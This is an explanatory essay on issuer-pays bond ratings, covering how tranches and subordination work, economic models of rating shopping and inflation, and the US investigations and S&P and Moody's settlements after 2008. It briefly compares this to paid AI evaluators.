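# Issuer-pays credit ratings and what happens when the evaluated party chooses its evaluator

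## How bond ratings work and who pays for them

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Nearly all ratings come from three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Since the 1970s, the borrowers that issue bonds have ordered and paid for most of these ratings, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Before 2008 the agencies gave their highest grade to large amounts of mortgage securities that later failed, and many critics blamed the issuer-pays arrangement. Others blamed poor models, or a fall in house prices that few people had planned for. The dispute matters outside finance because other evaluators are also paid by the party they evaluate, including some of the groups that test AI systems for the companies that build them.

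### What a rating is

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and resell. The issuer, which may be a company, a government or a trust set up for the purpose, promises to pay interest at a stated rate (the coupon) and to return the principal by a fixed date. If it misses a payment, it is in default.

S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the issuer has already defaulted. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of these grades, and each step on the finer scale, such as from AA to AA-minus, is called a notch. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on, with the numbers 1 to 3 in place of the signs. Bonds rated BBB-minus or better are "investment grade", and those rated lower are "speculative", or junk.

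S&P's and Moody's letter grades measure slightly different things. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, S&P's grades track the probability of default, while Moody's come closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. A bond with a 2 percent chance of default and a likely loss of half its value has an expected loss of 1 percent. But both agencies said that a grade means the same thing for every type of bond, so an AAA mortgage bond should be as safe as an AAA corporate bond. Investors who believed this had no reason to ask what kind of AAA bond they were buying.

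The agencies also insist that a rating is an opinion. Darcy explains in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* that an AAA grade expresses a belief that a bond is less likely to default than a lower-rated one, that it is not a guarantee, and that the agencies do not verify the private information issuers give them. Many investors nonetheless came to assume that AAA bonds never default, which had been very nearly true of AAA corporate bonds.

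That good record makes errors hard to spot. Moody's reported that 0.073 percent of investment-grade issuers defaulted in an average year between 1983 and 2006, or about seven in 10,000. Ashcraft and Schuermann ask what an observer should conclude if eleven in 10,000 default instead. The observer could conclude little, because if defaults were independent of one another, chance alone would produce eleven or more about one year in eight. An agency could therefore loosen its standard somewhat, and the change might not be clear from the default figures for years.

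### How losses climb through a pool of mortgages

Most of the trouble before 2008 involved residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are bonds paid from a pool of home loans. A bank or other lender sells thousands of mortgages to a trust, which raises the money to buy them by selling bonds. The trust passes the homeowners' monthly payments on to the bondholders. It sells several classes of bond, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order.

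A $100 million pool might be divided into three tranches: an $80 million senior tranche rated AAA, a $15 million mezzanine tranche rated BBB, and $5 million of unrated "equity". Losses reduce the equity first, then the mezzanine tranche, and reach the senior tranche only after both are gone.

| Loss on the pool | Equity loses | Mezzanine loses | Senior loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | nothing | nothing |
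| $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | nothing |
| $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | nothing |
| $25 million | $5 million | $15 million | $5 million |

A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche loses anything. Here it is 20 percent for the senior tranche and 5 percent for the mezzanine. If the pool loses a share L, a tranche with subordination s and width w (also shares of the pool) loses the fraction min(max(L − s, 0), w) / w of its principal.

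In principle, a rating agency decides how much subordination an AAA tranche needs by estimating a probability distribution for the pool's losses and picking the level that losses will exceed only as often as an AAA bond may default. In practice, it runs a severe stress test. *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), works through an example. If 40 percent of the loans default in the worst case and the trust recovers half the principal on each, the pool loses 20 percent, so the AAA tranche needs 20 percent of the pool beneath it.

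If the agency assumes that 36 percent of the loans default, or that the trust recovers 55 percent instead of 50, the requirement falls to 18 percent. With the same loans, the trust can now sell $82 million of AAA bonds and only $13 million of BBB bonds. If the original stress then occurs and the pool loses $20 million, AAA bondholders lose $2 million. They would have lost nothing under the stricter requirement.

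The arranger, usually an investment bank, designs the deal and often sells the bonds. It wants a larger senior tranche because AAA bonds pay the lowest coupons, which makes the deal cheaper to fund. In one 2006 deal, the AAA tranches paid between 0.07 and 0.24 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate, and the BBB tranche paid a full point over it. At those spreads, moving $2 million of a small pool from BBB to AAA would save about $17,000 a year. But in 2006 lenders and banks issued almost $449 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit histories. Moving 2% of that, about $9 billion, from BBB to AAA would save around $76 million a year.

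The coupons come from a deal that Ashcraft and Schuermann analyze in detail: $881 million of loans by New Century Financial, a subprime lender, securitized in mid-2006. Five AAA classes made up 79 percent of the deal, with 20.65 percent subordination. Below them were nine mezzanine classes, two lower classes and an equity slice of 1.4 percent. The slices were thin. The BBB class, for example, began to lose principal once pool losses passed 3.9 percent and had lost all of it at 5.15 percent. An error of little more than one percentage point in the loss forecast could therefore mean the difference between a bond that paid in full and one that paid nothing.

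The bondholders had one more cushion, excess spread, which is the interest the loans bring in beyond what the trust pays out. Borrowers in the New Century pool paid 8.30 percent on average, while coupons, servicing and a hedging contract cost 6.19 percent. The remaining 2.11 percent could absorb losses before any tranche did. Dealers estimated that a typical BBB-minus bond of that year, with 4.5 percent subordination, would start losing money only when pool losses reached 9 percent. How much protection to assume from excess spread is another modeling choice, because it depends on when losses come as well as how large they are.

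Arrangers then built collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) from existing debt, often the lower tranches of some 200 bonds, and divided each CDO into tranches of its own. When agencies rated a CDO, they relied mainly on the ratings of the bonds inside it and generally did not examine the underlying mortgages. In CDOs that Fitch rated, subprime residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) grew from 43 percent of the collateral on average in 2003 to 71 percent in 2006, according to the SEC. An overly generous rating on an RMBS tranche therefore became an input to the CDO's rating.

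### From manuals to issuer fees

John Moody, the founder of Moody's, sold manuals of ratings to bond investors at the start of the twentieth century, and investors kept paying for ratings for decades. Ashcraft and Schuermann date the switch to charging issuers to 1970 for Moody's and Fitch, with S&P following a few years later. Economists have since used that gap to measure how the switch affected ratings. By the time Darcy wrote, the three agencies earned roughly 90 to 95 percent of their revenue from issuers.

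The reason agencies began charging issuers is less certain than most accounts suggest. The best-known explanation is that photocopiers made copying cheap, so one subscriber could pass a manual's contents to any number of people who had not paid. Charging the issuer solves this problem because the issuer can recover the fee by paying investors slightly less interest, so everyone who relies on the rating contributes. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) lists this as one possibility. Another it lists is that agencies saw how much issuers had come to need ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions. A third explanation is that investors became nervous after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in June 1970 and defaulted on its short-term debt, and sound companies became willing to pay for ratings to reassure them. Darcy also mentions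 pressure from investors for more thorough and more expensive analysis.

These explanations are largely compatible. Photocopying and rising costs are reasons for an agency to want a new payer, and Penn Central and regulation are reasons for issuers to agree. Official status from regulators cannot have started the switch to issuer fees, because it came in 1975 and Moody's and Fitch were charging issuers five years earlier. This contradicts a popular account, given by the think tank Demos, in which the agencies switched after gaining that status. Older rules that mentioned ratings may have contributed.

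Rating agencies also faced pressure under the earlier investor-pays system. Demos describes big institutional investors using their influence to hold off downgrades or to learn of them in advance. An investor who already owned a bond lost money when its rating fell, and that investor was also the rating agency's customer.

### Why a high rating became valuable in itself

US regulators began using ratings in 1930, when the Federal Reserve used them to assess the bonds that banks held. A larger step came in 1973, when the SEC proposed using ratings in its net capital rule, which requires securities brokers to keep a cushion of sound assets. Under the rule, a broker must reduce the value of its bonds by a percentage, called the "haircut", before counting them toward the cushion. The SEC proposed a smaller haircut for well-rated bonds. If, hypothetically, the haircut were 5 percent for well-rated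 bonds and 15 percent for others, a broker holding $100 million of bonds could count $95 million if they were well rated and $85 million if they were not. The good rating would let the broker count an extra $10 million as capital, even if nobody believed the rating.

Under a rule like this, someone could set up an agency that rates everything AAA. To prevent this, the SEC decided to count only ratings from established firms, which it called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). Moody's, S&P and Fitch received the designation in 1975. The SEC set out no formal criteria for the designation until 1997, and it had no statutory power to supervise designated firms until Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. By 2008 ten NRSROs were registered, but the original three had issued almost 99 percent of outstanding ratings.

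Other rules later used ratings in the same way. Darcy cites an SEC count of at least 44 SEC rules and forms that referred to credit ratings. One of them exempted the trusts behind structured deals from regulation as investment companies if their bonds were rated in the top four categories. Laws or internal mandates also limited pension funds and insurers largely to investment-grade bonds.

John Coffee (2008), a Columbia law professor, told the Senate banking committee that an investment-grade rating works as a "regulatory license" to sell to institutions, and that issuers would keep buying such licenses even from agencies with no credibility left. This weakens the usual defense of issuer-pays, that an agency depends on its reputation and would be foolish to sacrifice it for one client. Reputation disciplines a seller when its customers can leave, and the rules in this market kept many of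 them from leaving.

Some buyers had their own reasons to want generous ratings, which complicates the picture of buyers as deceived. A fund manager who may buy only AAA bonds, and whose bosses compare returns with those of rival funds, does well by finding the AAA bond with the highest coupon. Ashcraft and Schuermann observe that structured bonds paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, which gave managers an incentive to buy them. They add that the higher yield should itself have been a clue that the bonds were riskier.

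### How a deal got its ratings before 2008

An RMBS trust is a legal shell with no employees, designed to survive the bankruptcy of whoever created it. So when people say the issuer ordered a rating, they mean the arranger did. The SEC's 2008 release describes the steps in the rating process, which were much the same at all three agencies.

The arranger began by sending an agency a file listing each loan's size, the borrower's credit score, the location of the house, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. It also sent a proposed set of tranches and the subordination for each. A lead analyst at the agency ran the loans through a model that used 40 to 60 characteristics per loan, worked out how much protection each rating required, and compared this with the proposal. If the arranger had offered 18 percent and the model's figure was 20, the analyst might conclude that the senior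 tranche deserved only AA. But the agency could also consider things the model left out, such as the quality of the company collecting the payments, and decide that 18 percent was enough for AAA.

The analyst then told the arranger the preliminary conclusion. The arranger could accept the lower grade or change the deal, for instance by moving 2 percent of the pool from the senior tranche to a junior one or by swapping some of the mortgages. The agency then checked the cash flows and legal documents. A committee voted on the final grades, and the agency usually told the arranger privately before publishing them. In most cases the arranger could appeal.

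The back-and-forth is not sinister in itself, since changes made in response to an agency's feedback can make a deal safer. But it does distinguish these ratings from ordinary corporate ones. An arranger can adjust a pool until it only just qualifies for AAA, and has a financial reason to stop there, while a manufacturer cannot quickly reorganize its factories to reach that rating. Any slack in the standard therefore results in extra AAA bonds. In the New Century deal, S&P and Moody's gave matching grades to every tranche. This could reflect two independent opinions in agreement, but it could equally mean that the arranger had adjusted the deal to meet both agencies' requirements.

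An arranger could show the same pool to more than one agency. Investors expected ratings from the big three and seldom looked beyond them, but they did not need all three; Darcy describes a norm of two, typically Moody's and S&P. The arranger could therefore drop whichever agency asked for the most subordination, and investors had no reliable way to find out. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) proposed that issuers disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they did not end up using, as well as final ratings they had obtained but left out, so that investors would know when an issuer might have shopped around.

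An agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a smaller "breakup fee" for work on a deal that went elsewhere. S&P charged up to 0.12 percent of the amount issued on structured deals, compared with a usual 0.0325 percent on corporate bonds, so a deal the size of New Century's could bring in about $1 million. A few large banks arranged many of these deals, so an analyst who held out for 20 percent risked losing fees on future deals as well as the current one. Darcy thinks issuer-pays became dangerous with structured deals. For corporate bonds, the general view before the crisis was that the conflict had done little harm.

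### Five powers inside one phrase

"Issuer-pays" means only that the issuer pays for the rating. In the deals just described, the arranger also chose the agency, supplied the data and largely controlled which opinions the public saw. One party need not hold all of these powers.

| Power | Moody's early manuals | A mortgage deal before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Investors who bought the manual | The arranger |
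| Choosing the rater | Investors chose a manual; the agency chose which bonds to cover | The arranger |
| Supplying information | Mostly the agency, from published accounts | The arranger, and the agency did not verify the data |
| Deciding on publication | The agency | The agency published, but normally only if the arranger hired it |
| Gaining from a good grade | The issuer, and investors who already held the bond | The arranger, the agency through its fee, and buyers bound by rating rules |

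A reform can change who pays for a rating, who chooses the agency, or who supplies the data without changing the other two. If every issuer paid a flat fee and a regulator assigned the agency at random, issuers would still pay, but arrangers could no longer reject a strict agency in favor of a lenient one. Having investors pay would remove the payment problem, but if the arranger still supplied unverified loan data, a false income figure could affect the rating as easily as before.

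The separation also helps clarify three terms that writers on ratings often use loosely. Rating shopping means seeking several opinions and buying or publishing only the most favorable. Suppose three agencies, each applying its own standard, require 20, 19 and 18 percent subordination for a AAA rating on the same pool. The arranger hires the one that requires 18 percent, so investors see the most lenient of the three opinions even though no agency has shaded its own. Shopping depends on who chooses the agency and which ratings are published, and it could happen even if ratings were free.

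Rating catering occurs when an agency loosens its own standard to win or keep a client. For example, an agency whose model requires 20 percent finds a reason to accept 18 because it expects to lose the business otherwise. Catering occurs only if the agency gains from satisfying the client, usually through the fee.

Rating inflation means that a bond gets a higher grade than the agency's own standard or the risk of loss warrants. Shopping and catering can both cause it, and so can an honest mistake, such as a model fitted to years in which house prices only rose. The three causes look the same to investors, who in each case hold an AAA bond with 18 percent of the deal beneath it to absorb losses when it should have had 20 percent. To tell them apart, investors would have needed evidence they did not have at the time: the opinions that arrangers never published, the gap between what an agency's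 model required and what its committee approved, and the messages that analysts and their managers sent one another while a deal was open.

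## What economic models predict when the rated party chooses its rater

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) point out in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that issuers had been paying for ratings for about thirty years before bias became a widespread concern. An explanation that blames issuer fees therefore also has to identify what changed. Economists have proposed that bonds became harder to grade, that agencies came to depend on a new line of business, that buyers grew more trusting, or that regulators made a high grade valuable even when it was wrong. Each explanation has its own model, and the simplest model accounts for the bias without assuming dishonesty.

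### The best of several honest opinions

Suppose every agency is honest and, on average, right. Each rating equals the bond's true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch. An issuer collects several ratings and publishes only the highest, so the published rating is the one with the most favorable error.

With two agencies, the gap between their errors averages 2/√π, or 1.13 notches. The midpoint of the errors averages zero, and the higher error is half the gap above it, so the published rating overstates quality by 0.56 notches on average. The highest of three ratings overstates it by an average of 0.85 notches, and the highest of ten by 1.54. An agency that checked all its own ratings, including those no issuer published, would find no bias.

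Real agencies' errors are correlated, since the arranger gives each agency the same loan file. If the correlation is 0.75, the bias from choosing the best of three ratings halves, to 0.42 notches. An issuer can't exploit an error that all the agencies share, such as the same overoptimistic forecast of house prices, by shopping among them, but publishing every rating would not remove that error.

The custom of showing two ratings also limits the damage. An issuer that consults three agencies and drops the strictest publishes two ratings that average 0.42 notches too high. The lower of those two is the middle opinion of the three, which has no bias, so a buyer who relies on it is protected on average. This protection weakens as the number of agencies grows. With ten agencies, the second-highest opinion is on average a full notch too high.

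A buyer who knows how many opinions the issuer collected can correct for the selection. If the issuer collected three, the buyer subtracts 0.85 notches from the published rating. The corrected rating has a standard deviation of 0.75 notches, which makes it more precise than a single rating (1.0) but less precise than the average of all three (0.58).

The correction fails when buyers don't know how many opinions each issuer collected. Suppose half of all issuers collect one opinion and half collect three, and everyone publishes only the best. Buyers who know these proportions but cannot tell the issuers apart will subtract the average bias of 0.42 notches. Their valuations are then right on average, but they undervalue the bonds of issuers who asked once by 0.42 notches and overvalue the others by the same amount. Issuers who asked once also learn that doing so costs them money.

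### Why complexity matters

Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise. In the calculation above, doubling the noise doubles the bias from picking the best of a fixed number of ratings. But their issuer also decides how many ratings to obtain and publish, and has a reason to publish more than one. Buyers dislike risk, and a second rating makes them more certain of what they are buying. In the model, the price of a share is

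p = (E − ρVx) / r

where E is the payoff buyers expect, V is their remaining uncertainty (the variance), x is the number of shares for sale, ρ measures dislike of risk, and r is the return on a safe investment. Hiding a bad rating raises E, while publishing it lowers V.

In their numerical example, buyers expect an unrated asset to pay 10, with a variance of 0.5. The issuer has 2.5 shares to sell and pays 0.3 for each rating it publishes. Suppose the ratings' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and two agencies return estimates of 10.2 and 9.8. The price is 9.10 a share if the issuer publishes both ratings and 8.96 if it publishes only the higher one. The second rating brings in 0.34 and costs 0.3, so the issuer publishes it. If the agencies instead return 11 and 9, publishing both still gives a price of 9.10, but publishing only the 11 gives 9.22, so the issuer hides the 9.

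Wide disagreements like this are rare for simple bonds and common for complex ones, so bias rises with complexity until ratings become so noisy that buyers mostly ignore them and issuers stop paying for them. Before that point, an issuer who plans to shop may design a more complex asset to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

Skreta and Veldkamp explain the thirty-year puzzle by the complexity of the securities being rated. Shopping did little harm while most bonds were simple, but issuance of CDOs built from structured securities then rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. They also show that if issuers publish only the best rating, adding agencies either increases the bias or leaves it unchanged.

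The model's weak point is its assumption that buyers take each published rating at face value and never allow for selection. Skreta and Veldkamp defend it by arguing that buyers had learned from decades of simple bonds, whose ratings were nearly unbiased, and would need a long record of complex bonds to discover that ratings had become more biased. That is plausible for a few years, but harder to believe of a large investor who knew that arrangers showed deals to several agencies.

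### What happens when buyers are suspicious

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, drop that assumption. In their model, the agencies are still honest, buyers understand the issuer's incentives, and the issuer initially knows no more about the project than buyers do.

If buyers can see which agencies an issuer has hired, the issuer gains nothing by hiding a rating. Buyers who know that two ratings exist but see only one assume the other is as bad as it could be. An issuer with a mediocre second rating therefore does better to publish it. The same reasoning then applies to the best of the ratings still hidden, and so on until issuers have published everything. Economists call this unraveling. A rule would only have to make issuers disclose their contacts with agencies, because they would then publish the ratings voluntarily to avoid buyers' suspicion.

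If the contacts are secret, investors can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never existed, so the unraveling stops. Suppose that 40 percent of projects are good, that each agency is right 80 percent of the time, and that a project is worth funding only if it is more likely good than bad. One high rating raises the chance that a project is good from 40 to 73 percent. One high and one low rating leave it at 40 percent. Suppose also that issuers who receive a high rating seek a second one half the time, and that issuers publish only the high ratings.

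A buyer who sees a single high rating can work out that there is a 27 percent chance of a hidden low one. The buyer therefore puts the chance that the project is good at 64 percent instead of 73, and still buys, but at a lower price. That price is fair on average. But projects with a hidden low rating still get funded, even though they have only a 40 percent chance of being good and nobody would have funded them after seeing both ratings.

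Secrecy can also hurt issuers, because they cannot credibly promise not to shop for ratings. Agencies have a reason to prefer secret contacts because they collect fees for the extra opinions. In an online appendix, Sangiorgi and Spatt derive analogous results for normally distributed ratings like those in the best-of-three calculation.

Their remedy is to make issuers disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. Skreta and Veldkamp see two practical difficulties with this. A conversation about how an agency might rate a hypothetical bond is hard to distinguish from a rating. And an issuer who dislikes a rating can change the deal slightly so that the rating no longer applies to it.

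### When the agency shades its own opinion

Now suppose the agency is willing to lie. Let F be the profit it gains now by giving a high grade it does not believe, d the chance that someone exposes it, and R the future profit it would then lose. It pays to inflate when

F > d × R

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive a condition of this form. The issuer pays only if it uses the rating, and it never uses a bad rating, so F is the whole fee. The agency is exposed only if its private doubts were correct and the bond then defaulted. If the agency's doubts are right 80 percent of the time and bad bonds default 10 percent of the time, d is 8 percent.

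| Situation | Gained now (F) | Chance of exposure (d) | Future profit at risk (R) | Expected loss (d × R) | More profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $1 million | 8% | $20 million | $1.6 million | Honesty |
| Boom, when only 4% of bad bonds default | $1 million | 3.2% | $20 million | $0.64 million | Inflation |
| Client who will bring two more deals if satisfied | $3 million | 8% | $20 million | $1.6 million | Inflation |

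The fee an issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on how many investors believe it. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into trusting ones, who take ratings at face value, and sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives. Suppose an issuer could sell unrated bonds to all investors for $6 million. With a false top grade, it could sell more bonds at a higher price and raise $20 million if everyone were trusting, but sophisticated investors buy nothing at that price. When half of investors are trusting, the false grade brings in $10 million, so the issuer will pay the agency up to $4 million for it. When four-fifths are trusting, it will pay up to $10 million. An agency that expects to lose $5 million from inflating the rating would do so only in the second case.

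Trusting investors may be fund managers who are bound by rating rules or whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform, so they need not be foolish. Bolton and colleagues expect more such investors in a boom, when checking seems less worthwhile. Booms therefore raise F and lower d, and the model predicts the worst ratings near the peak.

Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". This makes punishment more certain in their model than in practice, where a slightly looser standard can go unnoticed for years, as the earlier default figures showed. So d is smaller than the default rate implies.

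The inequality also covers only one deal at a time, although an agency can lose its reputation only once. Suppose an agency earns $10 million by inflating ten ratings, each with an 8 percent chance of exposure, and puts $20 million of future profit at risk. If the deals fail independently, the chance of at least one exposure is 57 percent and the expected loss is $11.3 million, so inflating the ratings is unprofitable. If the deals all fail together or not at all, the chance of exposure is still 8 percent and the expected loss is only $1.6 million, so inflating them is profitable. Mortgage bonds tend to fail together because a fall in house prices hurts them all.

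### When reputation stops working

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test the agencies' argument that reputation keeps them honest, using a model where reputation changes over time. The agency is either committed to honesty or opportunistic, and its reputation is the probability the market assigns to its being committed to honesty. A better reputation lets the agency charge more for a high grade. A project with a low grade does not go ahead, and the agency earns nothing from it.

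They find that reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. A simplified version of the inequality shows why. Suppose the agency can gain G this year by inflating ratings of complex products, its future profit from those products is worth ten times G, and the rest of its business is worth $20 million. If exposed, it would lose both the future profit and the other business, and the chance of exposure is again 8 percent. If G is $5 million, the expected loss is 8 percent of $70 million, or $5.6 million, and the agency stays honest. If G is $10 million, the expected loss is 8 percent of $120 million, or $9.6 million, and it inflates. The other business acts as a deposit that the agency forfeits if caught, and it stayed at $20 million while the gain from inflating doubled.

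Mathis and colleagues also find that once the agency's reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. A trusted agency can charge the most for an inflated rating, and one more accurate rating adds little to a reputation that is already nearly perfect. The agency can go through cycles of building trust with accurate ratings and then exploiting it with inflated ones. For the thirty-year puzzle, this means a long good record is weak evidence about what an agency will do when a lucrative new product arrives.

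The model has a single agency, so it cannot show whether competition would help. It also assumes that the market learns only from how rated projects turn out. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of this literature, Jeon and Lovo (2013) describe a model by Mariano in which an agency's concern for its reputation inflates ratings without any pressure from a client. An agency that wants to look accurate, but doubts its own information, gives whichever rating is most likely to match the outcome. When defaults are rare, that means giving a good grade even if its private information points to default.

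### More agencies, more chances to hide

In Bolton and colleagues' model, two honest agencies can produce a worse outcome than one. If there is only one agency and its report is bad, the issuer can hide it but has no good report to show instead. If there are two and they disagree, the issuer can hide the bad report and use the good one to sell to trusting investors, who never receive the information in the bad one.

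Competition has a smaller and less certain effect on lying. A second good report is usually worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies earns less from a false good report. But each also has less future profit to protect. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel, so with either one agency or two, an agency inflates ratings unless second-period profit counts for more than 1/d times first-period profit. If d is 8 percent, it would have to count for more than 12.5 times as much.

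The harm in the model comes from letting the issuer decide which of the competing opinions to use, so the result is not a general case for monopoly. Two honest agencies still do better than one that lies, and Bolton and colleagues show that two agencies would do best of all if every issuer had to buy a rating from both. Jeon and Lovo also cite a counterexample from insurance, where S&P began rating insurers in a market that A. M. Best had had to itself and applied stricter standards than A. M. Best did.

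Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend two changes together, since each fixes only one of the problems. Issuers would pay before they learn the rating, which removes the agency's reason to lie, and agencies would publish every rating they produce, which stops issuers from shopping for a better one.

The incentive to inflate ratings also exists outside the bond market. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model an online marketplace that rates its sellers and earns a commission on each sale. Nobody buys a rating in this market, but the platform still gains from generous ones because they lead to more sales.

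### When a rule makes the grade valuable

In the models covered so far, a rating is worth buying only if someone believes it. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, adds rules that favor highly rated securities, such as the lower haircuts described earlier. A high rating is then valuable both for the information it provides and for the favorable treatment it brings under those rules.

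When a rule makes AAA ratings valuable to issuers whether or not they are informative, an agency may stop investigating bonds. For example, an agency has 100 bonds to rate, half of them good, and investigating all of them costs $200,000. If it investigates and gives AAA only to the good ones, the information in each AAA rating is worth $10,000 to the issuer. If it gives AAA to everything, the ratings contain no information, but issuers still get the benefit that the rule attaches to AAA.

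| Value of the rule per AAA bond | Profit from investigating | Profit from rating everything AAA |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $300,000 | nothing |
| $4,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $8,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 |

Above $6,000 a bond, the agency does better by not investigating, even if buyers know that the grade means little.

Opp and colleagues find that such rules always increase the volume of highly rated securities but may make ratings either more or less informative. A rule could improve accuracy if careful work uncovers more bonds that deserve a high grade than it eliminates, because each extra one earns the agency the bonus from the rule.

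Jeon and Lovo describe a study by Kisgen and Strahan that provides evidence that buyers pay for the license itself. The study examined Dominion Bond Rating Service, a smaller agency that became an NRSRO in 2003. Interest rates on bonds it had rated responded to its new status, although the change gave investors no new analysis of those bonds. The response was strongest around the boundary between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most. The study does not show that agencies became less careful because buyers pay for the license.

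### Who orders the rating, and how hard the agency works

An agency can also produce inaccurate ratings by putting in too little effort. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) assume that accuracy depends on effort that nobody else can observe. They work out the best way to pay the agency when the firm orders the rating, when investors do, and when a planner does so on behalf of society. In their model, rating errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, and in both cases they are larger than is best for society.

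Part of the difficulty is that customers who can't see whether an agency did the work may have to pay it far more than the work costs. Suppose an agency that does $5,000 of work is right 90 percent of the time, and one that does none is right 60 percent of the time. A flat fee gives the agency no reason to do the work. A bonus for being right must be at least $16,700 to make the work worthwhile, because the work raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 30 percentage points. The customer then pays about $15,000 on average for $5,000 of work. If the extra accuracy is worth $12,000, the work would benefit society, but no customer will pay for it because the expected bonus exceeds that value.

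The same problem affects the upfront fees that Bolton and colleagues recommend. They acknowledge that an agency that has already been paid might do as little analysis as possible, and they want regulators to oversee its methods.

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, investor-pays is not better in every respect, because investors ask for ratings too often, including when the information is not worth its cost. According to an earlier version of *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, which arrangement is better overall depends on what people already believe about the project's quality. In that version, competition also lowers fees, which leads agencies to work less.

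Investors may also buy no ratings at all. In Skreta and Veldkamp's version of investor-pays, producing a rating has a fixed cost that its buyers share. If a rating costs $100,000 and 100 investors buy it, each pays $1,000. If nobody else is buying, an investor would have to pay the full $100,000, so no one buys. Even when some investors buy, others can learn part of what the rating contains by watching the bond's price. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, similarly conclude that investor-pays is efficient if it can overcome this free-riding, but not otherwise. Skreta and Veldkamp think large institutions, which bought most complex bonds, might buy ratings regardless of what others do.

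### Telling the explanations apart

All of these models can account for an undeserved AAA rating, but they make different predictions about which bonds will be overrated and when.

| Model | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skreta and Veldkamp | Selective publication inflates ratings more for complex bonds than for simple ones | The same inflation at every level of complexity short of the extreme |
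| Sangiorgi and Spatt | Buyers pay less for a bond when other ratings may be hidden; the bias disappears if contacts are public | Buyers who ignore missing ratings, or bias that survives full disclosure |
| Mathis and colleagues | Standards loosen as complex products bring in more of an agency's income | Standards that hold steady as that share rises |
| Bolton and colleagues | More inflation in booms and for large or repeat clients | Equal treatment of large and small clients |
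| Opp and colleagues | More highly rated securities after a rule begins to reward them | No increase after such a rule |
| Kashyap and Kovrijnykh | Fewer errors in ratings that investors order | Equal or better accuracy in ratings that issuers order |

Rating inflation that peaks in a boom fits Bolton and colleagues' model, but it also fits an honest agency whose rating model relies too heavily on recent good years. Differences between clients rated at the same time are more useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because a mistaken forecast of house prices should affect large and small arrangers alike. That is one reason researchers looked for such differences in the mortgage data.

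Kronlund tested the shopping predictions on corporate bonds in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favor the firm, especially when they had only one rating, and the effects were strongest for complex bonds. Bonds with these favorable ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default. But investors had allowed for the bias, as Sangiorgi and Spatt's model predicts. Skreta and Veldkamp's model assumes that investors don't. Buyers of corporate bonds had decades of defaults to learn from, while buyers of subprime mortgage bonds had a few years, nearly all of them while house prices were rising.

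## What the investigations and lawsuits found inside the agencies

Investors could not tell shopping, catering and honest mistakes apart, but US authorities could subpoena what managers wrote to one another while choosing a model or putting off a downgrade. They did so several times between 2008 and 2017 and found good evidence of catering at both S&P and Moody's, mostly in how the firms set their general criteria and much less in how they graded particular bonds.

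### Who investigated, and what the firms accepted

SEC staff were the first to report, in July 2008, and the SEC announced that they had found shortcomings at every firm they examined. According to the findings quoted by the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2008), the agencies had struggled with the number and complexity of mortgage deals since 2002, and none had comprehensive written procedures for rating them. The agencies also did not always document significant steps or manage conflicts of interest appropriately. An investigator cannot easily tell judgment from favoritism if nobody wrote down the reasons for a decision.

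In October 2008, a House committee published internal messages and took sworn testimony. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a bipartisan panel, released its final report. The subcommittee blamed the drive for market share and pressure from banks, but also inaccurate models, too few staff, and rules that made investors want top grades.

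In settling the lawsuits, S&P and Moody's each accepted a written statement of facts. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, with half going to a federal penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*. S&P's parent company said it would pay another $125 million to California's public pension fund, New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported. Moody's settled in January 2017 for $863.8 million. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, $437.5 million was a federal penalty and almost all the rest went to 21 states and the District of Columbia.

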